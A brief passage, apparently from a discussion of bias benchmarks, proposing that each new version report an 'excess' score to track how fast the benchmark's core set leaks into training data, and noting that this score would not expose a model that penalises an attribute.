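Publishing the excess with each new version would show how fast the core is leaking, which nobody has yet measured for a bias benchmark. The excess would not reveal a model that has learned to penalise an attribute, because that model would gain equally on both sets.
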